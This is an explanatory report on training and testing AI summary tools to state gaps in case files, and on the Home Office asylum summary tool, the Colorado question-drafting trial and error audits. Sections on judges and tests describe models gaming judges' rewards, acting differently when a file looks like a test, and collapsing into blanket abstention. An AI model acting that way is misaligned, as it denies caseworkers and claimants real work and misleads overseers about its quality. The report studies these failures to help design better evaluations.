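In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

Wei and colleagues used this method with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. In a group with one abstention and one invented answer, the abstention scores above the group's average and becomes more likely. If both scored −1, the model would learn nothing from the comparison. When most answers in a group are right, an abstention scores below the average and becomes less likely, so the same reward can encourage abstention on hard questions and discourage it on easy ones.

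The training used one set of factual questions with retrieved documents. On its test questions, the three-way reward reduced Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The two-way reward produced more right answers (60.3%), but 39.5% were wrong and the model almost never abstained. Giving half a point for abstaining reduced wrong answers further, to 15.8%, but raised abstentions from 24.0% to 33.7%. On the school maths problems where R-Tuning had made the model perform worse, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained on only 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

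*TIAR* (2026) shows that this reward sets the abstention threshold at 50%, because a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. A caseworker would probably not want a summary to state things that are barely more likely than not. *TIAR* replaces the fixed reward of 0 for abstaining with one that falls from 1 to −1 as the model's success rate on a question rises. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, also adjusts the reward for each question and reduces it when the model starts abstaining too much.

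*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* trains a model to judge whether it has enough information before solving a problem. When information is missing, the model scores 1 for abstaining and 0 for answering. When nothing is missing, it scores 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for abstaining. If q is the probability that information is missing and the model always solves complete problems, abstaining scores 2q − 1 on average and answering scores 1 − q, so abstaining scores higher only when q is above two thirds. That threshold suits a maths tutor better than a tool that summarises case files, where a hidden gap usually does more harm than a needless question.

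### Training that ends in silence

A reward can be right in theory and still produce a model that always abstains. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If the model answers with probability a, the training signal that could change a is proportional to a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but about 0.01 at a = 0.01, roughly 25 times weaker. If early answers lose more points than they gain, a falls and the signal weakens with it.

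Developers usually add a second force that holds the model near its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that this force contains the same factor, so it fades too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from negative towards zero, which looks like progress. Within ten training steps in their experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could demonstrably still solve. The collapse requires, among other conditions, that answering everything loses points on average and that the decision to answer depends on a mechanism that many questions share.

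Arora and colleagues found the same fragility in a small maze game. The program could head for the goal or take an easy path to a safe square. When the safe square earned 0.3 or more, standard training soon produced a program that always went there, and when it earned 0.1, the program hardly ever did. Their remedy is to maximise

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error),

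where c is the value of the safe option. As success becomes very unlikely, the first logarithm drops steeply, which keeps a strong signal to try again.

Researchers trained one language model on maths problems at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction. Its behaviour carried over fairly well to the varied questions of AbstentionBench, where its F1 for abstaining rose from 0.472 with a fairly bold instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. An ordinary instruction-trained model of the same size scored 0.590. This fits with Moon's finding that a model trained on a few stated thresholds did not reliably follow others, so an agency should use only the levels of caution its model was trained on.

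Che and colleagues prefer not to let the model choose whether to withhold an answer. It always answers and also reports its confidence, c, and training rewards it with 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is 70%, reporting 70% scores 0.79 on average and reporting 100% scores 0.70, so the model does best by reporting its confidence accurately. Software then withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold. For a case file, the model could report for each element how likely it is that the file answers the question, and the agency could change the threshold without retraining. But confidence scores don't always carry over to new material. When Moon calibrated them on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another, the external threshold did worse at 75% than just offering the phrase "I abstain", so the agency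 would have to calibrate on its own files.

### How many gaps to plant

The mixture of training files can undo a sensible reward. Take each element of the legal test in each file as one item. A correct gap statement earns 1 point, a missed gap costs 2, a false alarm costs 1 and a rightly unflagged item earns 0. Suppose a model reports 70% of real gaps and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other items. If g is the share of items that are gaps, its average score is

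g × (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2) − (1 − g) × 0.1 = 0.2g − 0.1.

A model that flags everything scores g − (1 − g) = 2g − 1, and one that flags nothing scores −2g.

| Share of items that are gaps | Detector | Always flag | Never flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.10 | −0.96 | −0.04 |
| 20% | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.20 | −1.20 |

When 20% of the items are gaps, the detector easily outscores both always flagging and never flagging. At 60%, always flagging scores ten times as much as the detector, so training would push the model towards a standard warning under every heading. At 2%, never flagging scores highest. With these rewards, the detector scores highest only when gaps make up more than about 4.5% and less than half of the items.

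This is because a missed gap is weighted so heavily that it is better to flag an item whenever the chance of a gap is above 25%. In the 60% mixture, even an item that the detector has passed as sound has a one-in-three chance of being a gap, so it is better to flag that item too.

The agency could respond by raising the penalty for false alarms. With a penalty of 2 points per false alarm, the detector would score −0.02 in the 60% mixture and always flagging would score −0.20. Liang and colleagues tested the effect of penalizing a model for abstaining on answerable questions. Without a penalty, their model abstained on 36.2% of answerable questions and 82.4% of unanswerable ones. With a penalty of 1 point, those rates fell to 20.4% and 68.1%. About 30% of their training questions for reinforcement learning were unanswerable. A version trained without any unanswerable questions abstained on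 only 4.4% of those in the test.

Keeping the mixture realistic is better still. If each file has five elements and the agency changes one of them in one of two copies, one item in ten is a gap. At that rate the detector outscores a model that never flags, but a model that is still weak early in training may not. A model with 20% hits and 10% false alarms would score −0.23, against −0.20 for never flagging. This is a good reason to fine-tune on examples before starting with rewards, as Liang and colleagues did.

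### Testing with paired files

The same kind of pair makes a good test. The agency runs its tool on the complete file and on a copy in which only one document differs, then compares the summaries. The tool passes if the gap statement appears only in the summary of the changed copy and the two summaries otherwise have the same content.

A tool fails the last condition if it responds to a missing scan report by adding "the records may be incomplete" at the top, or by weakening the consultant's diagnosis. Some changes elsewhere in the summary are correct, because they follow from the gap. If the summary of the complete file says that the scan explains the pain, the summary of the file without the scan report should leave that sentence out. Whoever removes the report should list such sentences in advance. The test should compare claims rather than exact wording, since a model may word the same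 point differently each time.

A tool that always abstains can look careful unless it is also tested on the complete file. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from research on the Arctic, once with the right answer among the options and once without it. With the right answer present, the models abstained between 0% and 63% of the time. Removing it raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. How often a model abstains therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether it detects missing information. The test was narrow, since the models only had to reject a list of options, but a summary tool could fail in the same way.

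Repeating a test shows how consistently the tool reports a gap. A tool that misses a certain gap in 20% of runs has an 80% chance of passing a single test, but only an 11% chance of passing ten in a row. Testers also need to run the tool on the complete file several times, to see how much the summary varies when nothing in the file has changed.

Other pairs should keep the gap and change a detail that should not affect it. The agency can give the claimant another nationality, have the same statement translated from another language, or rewrite a fluent letter in halting English. The gap statements about the medical notes should stay the same. If the tool reports missing records for claimants from one country but not another, claimants will get unequal treatment before a caseworker starts reading. Some other parts of the summary may rightly change with nationality, which can be material in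 an asylum claim. Style needs particular attention because, according to Liang and colleagues, abstention learned from fine-tuning often fails when somebody rephrases the question.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the tool passes all n independent tests. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect result.

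| Tests without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single miss in 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%. The limit applies only to the mixture of gaps in the test. If the 300 tests cover five kinds of gap equally, only 60 of them test for unasked questions. Even if the model misses none of them, the agency can claim only that its miss rate for unasked questions is below about 5%. The agency also needs to count false alarms separately, using the complete files.

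Ten runs on one file don't count as ten independent tests, and neither do 30 different gaps planted in one claimant's file, because the same handwriting, layout and consultant appear in all of them. For a limit of 1%, the agency needs about 300 different original files. It should count one run from each, chosen in advance, and use the repeats only to study variation.

### Artificial gaps can be too easy

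Even 300 passes are weak evidence of how a model will handle real files if planted gaps are easier to notice than real ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) points out that in one widely used dataset the unanswerable questions differ from the answerable ones in genre and vocabulary, so a model or a detector can tell them apart without understanding what is missing. The researchers also tested naturally occurring questions that rest on a false assumption. Measures of five models' confidence in their answers separated these from sound questions hardly better than chance (AUROC 0.50 to 0.58). When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B whether each question's premise was sound, it gave questions with sound premises an average score of 0.93 and those with false premises 0.84.

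The result is a warning against training methods that rely on such confidence measures, although it concerns false assumptions rather than missing documents. *CalibraRL* (2026) trains models to answer from supplied documents or abstain, and it measures confidence by the average probability of the words in an answer. A fluent sentence about a scan could score well on that measure whether or not the file contains the scan report.

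*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* reduces giveaways by taking both questions in a pair from the same paragraph and allowing at most three pairs from any one article. Paired case files provide much the same control. An agency should also collect real files where caseworkers have already found gaps, and report the results on those separately. If the tool detects 98% of planted gaps but 70% of natural ones, the agency should plan around the 70% figure.

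### Tests that the model can tell apart from real work

A model might also behave differently if a file shows signs of being a test, such as invented addresses, clean scans or a lack of duplicate pages. It is not known whether current summary tools pick up on such signs, but small differences in a prompt can change how often a model abstains. Besides the effect of offering the phrase "I abstain", Moon found that a version of OLMo 3 7B trained to abstain according to a threshold stopped abstaining when the prompt contained one extra line.

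The test should therefore use the exact prompt, template and software that caseworkers use. It should also use copies of real files, with names and other identifying details replaced, rather than files written for the test. If the supplier later adds a line to the prompt, even a harmless one about layout, the agency has to run the test again.

### Models that learn to please the judge

During reinforcement learning, thousands of summaries have to be scored, usually by another model acting as a judge. Training then favours whatever the judge scores highly, even when the score is wrong. In Fox and colleagues' experiments with clinical notes, all eight judge designs were much worse at detecting omissions than additions. A model trained on such a judge's scores could learn to leave out anything difficult.

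A model can learn to earn the easy part of a reward without learning the harder part. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, the reward for an unanswerable question was 0.3 points for writing "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly identifying the missing information. Without the initial fine-tuning, the model learned to abstain on 65.1% of these questions but identified the missing information in only 8.5%. Liang and colleagues attribute this to a weak starting model that rarely earned the larger reward, so the model may not have been exploiting the judge. Either way, a caseworker would get a summary full of statements that information is missing, without being told what to ask for.

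One precaution is to use different judges for training and testing. Liang and colleagues trained against a small, strict judge, partly because it would be harder to exploit, and tested with o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model. They still list their dependence on model judges as a limitation. Wei and colleagues rescored their results with three judges from different developers and got similar figures, with 18% to 20% of answers wrong each time. The model is therefore unlikely to have just learned one judge's quirks, but all three judges could still miss the same errors. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies the same idea to training by combining several unreliable measures to decide which summary the model should prefer.

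Planted gaps are simpler to check because the agency already knows the answer. For the conflicting dates, ordinary software can look for both months and both sources, and reject any sentence that presents one month as correct. But simple rules also produce errors. In Moon's study, on 60 of the replies where a rule-based grader and a model grader disagreed, the model's verdict matched the human-checked label 87% of the time and the rule's only 10%. So people should read a random sample of the output at every stage of training, and the final test should use files that neither the supplier nor the training software has had.

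## How caseworkers use summaries and suggested questions

Even a well-tested tool will sometimes leave the employer's letter out of a summary. This does little harm if the caseworker reads the letter anyway. The Home Office relies on caseworkers to read the original material when they use its asylum interview tool, but critics doubt that busy officials will do so.

### What 23 minutes of saved reading means

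Officials must read all the evidence before they decide an asylum claim, according to Norris. None of the 11 users the Home Office interviewed after the pilot felt that a summary had influenced their decisions. Reviewers who checked a sample of decisions upheld a similar proportion whether or not the official had the tool. In October 2026 a spokesperson said the department's AI tools "cannot be used in isolation", Bot Mutiny reports.

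The pilot's saving of 23 minutes per case came from time spent reviewing transcripts, so Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead of the transcript. The barristers who advised Open Rights Group find it hard to see how the tool could save any time if officials had to read the whole transcript to check each summary. They therefore suspect that officials rely materially on the summaries. Open Rights Group adds that checking a model's output often increases the workload. Tony Vaughan, a Labour MP and barrister quoted in Computing, said that AI "can never be a substitute for reading all the documents".

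Reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes on average without the tool and 49 with it, but officials who used the tool may still have read every page. If a typical transcript has 30 pages of 300 words, and officials read 240 words a minute, one full reading takes about 38 minutes. Officials would then have had time for almost two readings without the tool and one with it. The summary could have replaced the second reading, which fits users' description of it as a refresher. But if a typical transcript has 50 pages, one reading takes about 63 minutes, and many users can't have read every page at that speed. The Home Office doesn't give the average transcript length or separate times for first and later readings.

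Using a summary only in place of rereading the transcript is still risky. An official who reads the transcript in May and writes the decision from the summary in July has to remember whatever the summary left out.

### What the pilot could show about reliance

The Home Office says that during the pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before officials saw it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. This protected claimants, but it removed the cases that would have shown whether officials notice a bad summary. In live use, officials see most summaries before any specialist does.

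The interviews are weak evidence because people often don't know what has influenced them. Most survey respondents felt that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, which is an influence, and often a welcome one. This contradicts the view, which the Home Office also reports, that a summary could not influence a decision because it replaces no stage of the process.

The barristers take the finding on sampled decisions to mean that similar proportions had the same outcome in both groups, which they call an inadequate measure of quality. The Home Office's wording suggests a somewhat better measure. Reviewers apparently decided whether to sustain each decision, and none of their reasons for not sustaining one concerned the tool. But the Home Office doesn't say how many decisions the reviewers checked. If they checked 40 from each group and sustained 75% of both, the true rates could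 still differ by about 19 percentage points in either direction. The barristers would rather measure how often the tool identified or disregarded material facts.

Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that a Cabinet Office evaluation body had reviewed and agreed the methods. They may well have been reasonable for a small feasibility study, and the Home Office recommended a full evaluation after deployment. Outsiders can't easily look further into the pilot. In June 2026 the UK's information regulator, the ICO, let the department withhold the information that someone had requested about the evaluation. Its decision, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), accepted exemptions for policy-making and for material supplied in confidence.

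The department regularly checks the quality of decisions, including whether officials considered all the documents, but a reviewer can't see how someone read a transcript. The barristers suggest software that makes officials view the source material and records each step. That record would show if an official never opened the transcript, but not if they scrolled through it without reading it.

Officials can also report bad summaries to a feedback inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. Officials could have noticed few faults, or they could have rarely bothered to report them. Illingworth thinks the number reflects how officials use the inbox more than how good the summaries are.

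### Experiments on over-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss something because the computer didn't point it out. A caseworker who overlooks the five missing months because the summary doesn't mention them makes the second kind of mistake.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it, although both groups had the same accurate instruments. The experiment is old and used students, but their situation closely resembles that of a caseworker who has a full transcript next to an incomplete summary.

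Trained professionals also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnostic advice from ChatGPT on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI.

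Two studies of officials are more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found that Dutch civil servants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The experiment took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made the participants wary. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania whose software had sometimes displayed wrong risk scores because of a fault. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, evidently because they used other information they had about each family.

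All the professionals in these studies received a score, a prediction or a diagnosis, which they could compare with their own view of the case. A summary also helps form that view. Alsherif and Deen argue that having a human sign off the decision doesn't solve the problem, because the tool has already shaped the information the human sees.

Most direct evidence on how summaries change judgements comes from settings very different from official decisions. For example, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa et al., 2025) found that people were more willing to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. This shows that a summary can shift a reader's judgement, but not how much it would shift an official's, especially if the official also reads the original.

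A reader's mistake matters less if someone else can correct it. The barristers accept that summaries could be very useful to a judge preparing for a hearing, because the lawyers can point out at the hearing anything the judge has missed. Asylum claimants never see the summary, so they can't correct a caseworker's mistakes in this way before the decision.

### Suggested questions in Colorado

A tool can also help with gaps by suggesting what to ask. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of such a tool in Colorado's unemployment-insurance system. The team included Ho and Martin, who also co-wrote *Evaluation as Due Process*.

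In Colorado, a person who claims unemployment benefits explains why they left their job, and the employer gives its own account. If the accounts conflict or lack detail, an adjudicator sends follow-up questions to one or both parties. This exchange can take weeks. Many adjudicators keep their own stock questions to copy and adapt.

The tool has two models. One reads the claim and suggests topics to follow up, such as an accusation of falling asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator picks from these topics and can add instructions. The other model then drafts questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. Both models are versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, so they could run inside the agency's own secure system, but they are old and small by late 2026 standards. The question-drafting model was trained on 46,000 examples based on the work of adjudicators whom managers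 considered among the most experienced.

Magesh and colleagues ran a randomised crossover trial, in which each participant works both with and without the tool. Eight adjudicators wrote questionnaires for ten past claims a week. The researchers randomly chose who started with the tool, and each adjudicator then switched every week. The 200 claims came from more than 94,000 cases that began with the worker quitting, and none of the eight had handled them before. Four adjudicators worked on each claim, two with the tool and two without. The researchers collected 788 drafts rather than 800 because one adjudicator was promoted partway through.

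Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing where either came from. They saw the two kinds of draft from the trial, questionnaires written by the model alone, and the questionnaires the agency had sent when it first handled the claim.

The tool saved an average of 4 seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear 80% of the time (p = 0.8). Adjudicators finished a few more drafts in under two minutes, but only for claims that were already quick. On complex claims, they spent about as much time editing the model's questions as the model had saved them.

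Adjudicators followed up on 87% of claims with or without the tool. When they did, they asked an average of 4.3 questions with it and 3.8 without it (p = 0.002). The researchers had worried that easier drafting would lead staff to send questions when they already had enough information, but found no sign of this.

The reviewers' judgements on quality were as follows:

| Drafts compared | Comparisons | Reviewers' preference |
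|---|---|---|
| Adjudicators with the tool and without it | 750 | No clear preference (p = 0.37) |
| The two adjudicators who said it often helped them find topics, with the tool and without it | 96 | Strongly for the tool (p < 0.001) |
| Adjudicators with the tool and the model alone | 202 | For the adjudicators (p < 0.001) |
| The model alone and the original questionnaire | 90 | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% (p = 0.1) |
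| Adjudicators without the tool and the original questionnaire | 105 | Adjudicators 56%, original 26% (p = 0.001) |

All eight adjudicators nevertheless found the tool useful. Six said they would use it regularly, and half thought it saved them time. A survey alone would have made the tool look like a success. This is a reason to be cautious about the Home Office's pilot, in which 65% of survey respondents wanted to keep using the summaries. Magesh and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI help led software engineers to write less secure code while feeling more confident that it was secure.

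### Why the average gain disappeared

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why the model seemed to beat the original questionnaires but didn't help the people in the trial. The eight adjudicators may have been more expert than the agency's average. They also had no backlog, and the trial software showed them all the relevant information in one place. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect).

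Each explanation fits the last row of the table, where the same adjudicators, working without the model, did better than past practice. The researchers conclude that the model performs about as well as an experienced adjudicator in ideal conditions. They expect it to improve quality in practice, especially when an agency has a surge of claims and many new staff.

That is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. The comparison between the model and the original questionnaires used 90 judgements and had a p-value of 0.1, above the usual cut-off of 0.05, although the paper's discussion calls the model's advantage significant. Even if the advantage is real, new staff with a backlog might use the model's questions less carefully than the eight adjudicators did.

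The two adjudicators' results are the most interesting for gap statements. They asked 1.1 more questions on average with the tool. Reviewers strongly preferred the other adjudicators' drafts to theirs when the tool wasn't used, but this difference disappeared when it was. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool may help less experienced staff and make the quality of questionnaires depend less on who handles the claim.

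However, they formed this group from answers to a survey about the tool, not from years of experience. The group had only two people, and people who got better results with the tool would be more likely to say it had helped. A trial that sorted staff by experience or past quality scores before they used the tool would be much more convincing.

Adjudicators in the trial used 22% of the drafts without edits and disregarded only 1% entirely. Magesh and colleagues see no evidence of automation bias in these figures, particularly since reviewers preferred the edited versions to the model's own. But adjudicators may have left a draft unedited because it was good, and a draft they edited could still lack an important question. The researchers didn't plant mistakes in the suggestions or remove important topics from them, so the trial can't show whether adjudicators would have noticed either problem.

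### From a gap statement to a phone call

A gap statement and a suggested question serve a similar purpose. "The interviewer did not ask about care at night" should lead a caseworker to ask, "Do you need help at night?" But either one helps the claimant only if someone asks the question and takes the answer into account. The Colorado trial measured the questionnaires but not the replies, the decisions or the number of appeals.

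Acting on a suggestion was also easy in Colorado, because the adjudicators' task was to write questions and the tool had already drafted some. By contrast, a caseworker acting on a gap statement may have to phone the claimant, write to a hospital and keep the file open for weeks. The unchanged 87% suggests that prompts may affect what staff ask more than whether they ask.

Some simple arithmetic shows why skill and workload matter. Let u be the chance that a caseworker notices a gap unaided, r the chance that the summary reports it, and a the chance that the caseworker acts on a gap they know about. Without gap statements, the chance of an inquiry is a × u. With them, it is

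a × [1 − (1 − u)(1 − r)],

if the summary is equally likely to report gaps that the caseworker would and wouldn't notice. The difference is a × r × (1 − u). With r at 70% and invented values for the others, 100 material gaps would lead to these numbers of inquiries:

| Caseworker | Notices unaided (u) | Acts (a) | Inquiries without gap statements | Inquiries with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, with time | 80% | 90% | 72 | 85 |
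| New, with time | 40% | 90% | 36 | 74 |
| New, with a backlog | 40% | 30% | 12 | 25 |

The tool helps the new caseworker with time most, adding 38 inquiries. A backlog cuts that gain to 13, because the caseworker now knows about many gaps but doesn't act on them. Over-reliance could make the tool harmful. If the experienced caseworker stops looking for gaps and notices only 20% of them unaided, inquiries with the tool fall to 68, fewer than the 72 without it.

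Britain's asylum system has inexperienced staff and pressure to decide quickly. The borders inspector's report, *An inspection of asylum casework*, found that managers had focused on productivity and put little or no equivalent emphasis on quality. It also says that recruitment was rushed, entry standards were lowered, and training was shortened without allowing for new recruits' lack of skills. The Home Office wants at least 75% of interviews and decisions to reach the top two quality grades, but its main decision-making units had missed this target for over two years. The inspection ended before the summary tool went live, so the tool can't explain these results. Officials in these conditions may have the least time to act on statements about gaps in a file, even though they may need them most.

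Training could help, but it is unclear what training officials receive. Alsherif and Deen report that a minister cited a general course called "AI for all" but gave no details of its content or length. Open Rights Group says that ministers' letters and replies to information requests give conflicting accounts of the training.

An agency can make gap statements easier to act on. The software could draft the letter to the hospital. Managers could allow extra time for a file with a material gap, so that a caseworker who makes inquiries doesn't miss a productivity target. The caseworker could record whether they asked, and either what reply they got or why they decided not to ask. After a few months, the agency would know which gap statements lead to inquiries and which ones staff ignore.

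Some gaps needn't reach the caseworker. Magesh and colleagues suggest checking a claim for missing information while the person is still filling it in. An online form for the invented disability benefit could ask about care at night before the claimant submits it. This could save weeks of correspondence about a question nobody had asked, though it wouldn't recover the inaudible answer in a later interview.

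An agency could use the Colorado design to find out how its own caseworkers respond. It would give them closed files under three conditions: with a summary that correctly states the gap, with a summary that hides it, and with no summary. Each caseworker would work under all three conditions, on different files and with a normal time limit. The agency would then count how often caseworkers noticed the gap and how often they drafted an inquiry. If they noticed fewer gaps with the summary that hides the gap than with no summary, that summary would be making them less alert.

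## Error audits of summaries in live use

An agency needs an error audit to find out how many of the summaries its caseworkers receive in ordinary work are bad. Reviewers take a sample of real summaries, compare each with its file and record the faults. Experiments on closed files can show how caseworkers react to a bad summary, but not how often they receive one. The Home Office has audited its asylum interview tool in this way, and some of the results are public.

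### The Home Office's two sets of results

Specialists checked every summary in the 2024 pilot and rejected 9%. The Home Office didn't publish the number of summaries or a breakdown of the faults. If the 334 cases that officials logged with the tool include every summary that passed, the specialists rejected about 33 out of 367. Of the tool's users, 23% still weren't fully confident in the summaries that passed. If the 23% comes from the 26-person survey, it represents six people.

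In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that officials must read all the evidence, and that the department was setting out its approach to evaluating the tool. The reply didn't mention any check that would stop a bad summary before an official saw it. In answer to another question that month about error rates, Norris gave the 9% figure from the pilot.

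Subject-matter experts at the Home Office then checked 203 summaries between April and July, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's article *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. The detailed results come from the department's answers to a freedom-of-information request on WhatDoTheyKnow. Illingworth reports that 139 summaries passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 without a stated result. Any summary that fails or that a reviewer flags goes to a second review, and 30 of the 56 summaries reviewed a second time failed that review.

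The failure rate at the first review was 45/203, or 22%. With p = 0.222 and n = 203, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 2.9 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% interval of 16% to 28%. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate for samples of this size, gives 17% to 28%. Other ways of counting give rather different rates:

| Way of counting | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
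|---|---|---|---|
| First review, all summaries | 45 of 203 | 22% | 17–28% |
| First review, only summaries with a stated result | 45 of 184 | 24% | 19–31% |
| First review, if all 19 others also failed | 64 of 203 | 32% | 26–38% |
| Second review, as a share of all summaries | 30 of 203 | 15% | 11–20% |

These intervals assume that the specialists chose the summaries at random. If they picked difficult interviews, or summaries that officials had complained about, the rate for all summaries could be well below 22%. If they picked short interviews to save time, it could be higher.

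The 15% is not a reliable correction of the 22%, because the second review could correct errors in only one direction. If all 45 failures were among the 56 reviewed again, at most 11 of the 56 had only been flagged. Since the second reviewers didn't fail 26 of the 56, they must have overturned at least 15 of the 45 failures. Reviewers who disagree that often about failures probably disagree about some passes too, but most of the 139 passes had no second reading. If a second reader had failed just 14 of them, the total would have been 44 out of 203, or 22%.

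### What counts as a failure

The marking form has five criteria, but only two can cause a summary to fail. In September 2026 the department said that reviewers fail a summary if they judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency with the transcript. A summary that leaves out the most important facts from the interview gets a low score for relevance, another of the five criteria, but that score can't cause it to fail.

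In a hypothetical asylum interview, the claimant says that the police detained them twice and that a cousin heard the police had come to the house. The interviewer never asks whether the claimant could live safely in another part of the country.

| Fault in the summary | Criterion affected | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the police detained the claimant five times | Consistency | Fail, if the score drops to 2 or less |
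| Leaves out the cousin's report | Relevance | Pass |
| Doesn't mention that nobody asked about living elsewhere | Not consistency or relevance | Pass |

The official has to weigh the cousin's report as evidence, and the unasked question could decide the claim. A summary can introduce a case well and still leave out the deciding fact. The worst omissions may still count under the usefulness criterion, because a reviewer might fail a summary that left out too much to orient a reader.

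The form makes sense if the summary is only an aid and the official reads the whole transcript. On that view, a summary without the cousin's report still serves its purpose. This defence weakens as officials rely more on summaries. The department could answer much of the criticism by publishing the relevance scores its reviewers have already recorded for these summaries.

### Did the tool get worse?

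Open Rights Group reports that the error rate was higher in live use (22%) than in the pilot (9%). Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large in samples of about this size, but the two checks used different rules, so the difference doesn't show that the tool got worse.

Suppose that of 100 summaries, five contradict the transcript, four omit important information, and 17 are accurate but too vague to be useful. The pilot's specialists would have removed nine, the five contradictory summaries and the four with omissions. Reviewers using the live form would fail 22, the five contradictory ones and the 17 vague ones. The same summaries would therefore produce both published figures.

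The comparison could also understate the problem. Suppose instead that 22 summaries contradict the transcript and another 20 leave out important facts but are still useful for orientation. The result would again be 22% under the live form, but 42% under the pilot's rule.

The reviewers and cases changed as well. Technical specialists checked the pilot summaries, and people who know asylum casework may notice different faults. The Home Office chose the two pilot units because they were available, whereas the live tool is for all asylum caseworkers. To find out whether the tool has changed, the department could have the same reviewers mark a mix of pilot and live summaries without knowing which are which.

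### How small is 0.3%?

Open Rights Group also estimates that specialists checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Nobody outside the Home Office knows how many summaries that was, so the estimate uses the department's average of 17,515 asylum cases a month, or about 70,000 over four months. The 203 summaries checked are 0.3% of that total.

The true share is probably higher. The tool went live on 27 April, so the period was closer to three months than four, which would reduce the total to about 55,000 cases and raise the share to 0.4%. A case handled in a given month also may not produce a new interview summary. Illingworth makes the same calculation and points out that the Home Office could replace the estimate with an actual figure.

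Auditing only a small share of summaries has little effect on how precisely the error rate can be measured, since a random sample of 203 gives almost the same precision whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000. The small share matters more for protecting individual claimants, because officials now receive nearly every summary without a specialist having checked it. In the pilot, a specialist checked every summary before it reached an official.

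The sample is also too small to compare groups of claimants. If it covered ten interview languages equally, each would have about 20 summaries. Four failures out of 20 would give a rate of 20% with an interval of 8% to 42%, so the department could easily miss a serious problem with one language. The pilot evaluation found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but the pilot was too small to test properly for differences between other groups. The evaluation therefore recommended continuous monitoring after rollout, including whether the tool's effects differed between kinds of case.

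### The department's replies and outside scrutiny

The department's only mandatory quality check is on whether officials read all the evidence, and it does not cover the summary, according to Illingworth. Specialists do sample the summaries, as Open Rights Group's own findings show, so the group's claim that the summaries have no quality assurance is overstated. The department has at least measured the tool's errors in live use and disclosed some of the results. Anna Turley, Norris's successor, confirmed in August that testing of the department's policy search tool had stopped.

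The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". But officials already use them on real claims, and faults are easier to correct before officials have relied on the tools for thousands of decisions. The drawback of an early audit is that the department might soon replace the version it describes.

The department has also left both tools off the government's public register of algorithms, where the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have all listed their summarising tools. It says it is completing its entries retrospectively. Alsherif and Deen report that the department, when asked in April 2026, confirmed it had not followed the principles in the AI Playbook, the government's guidance on using AI.

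No inspection of the tools had taken place when Open Rights Group published its findings on 12 October. In late August, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *Current inspections* (2026) listed three completed inspections awaiting publication and two in progress, none about AI. The inspector has since asked Open Rights Group for information.

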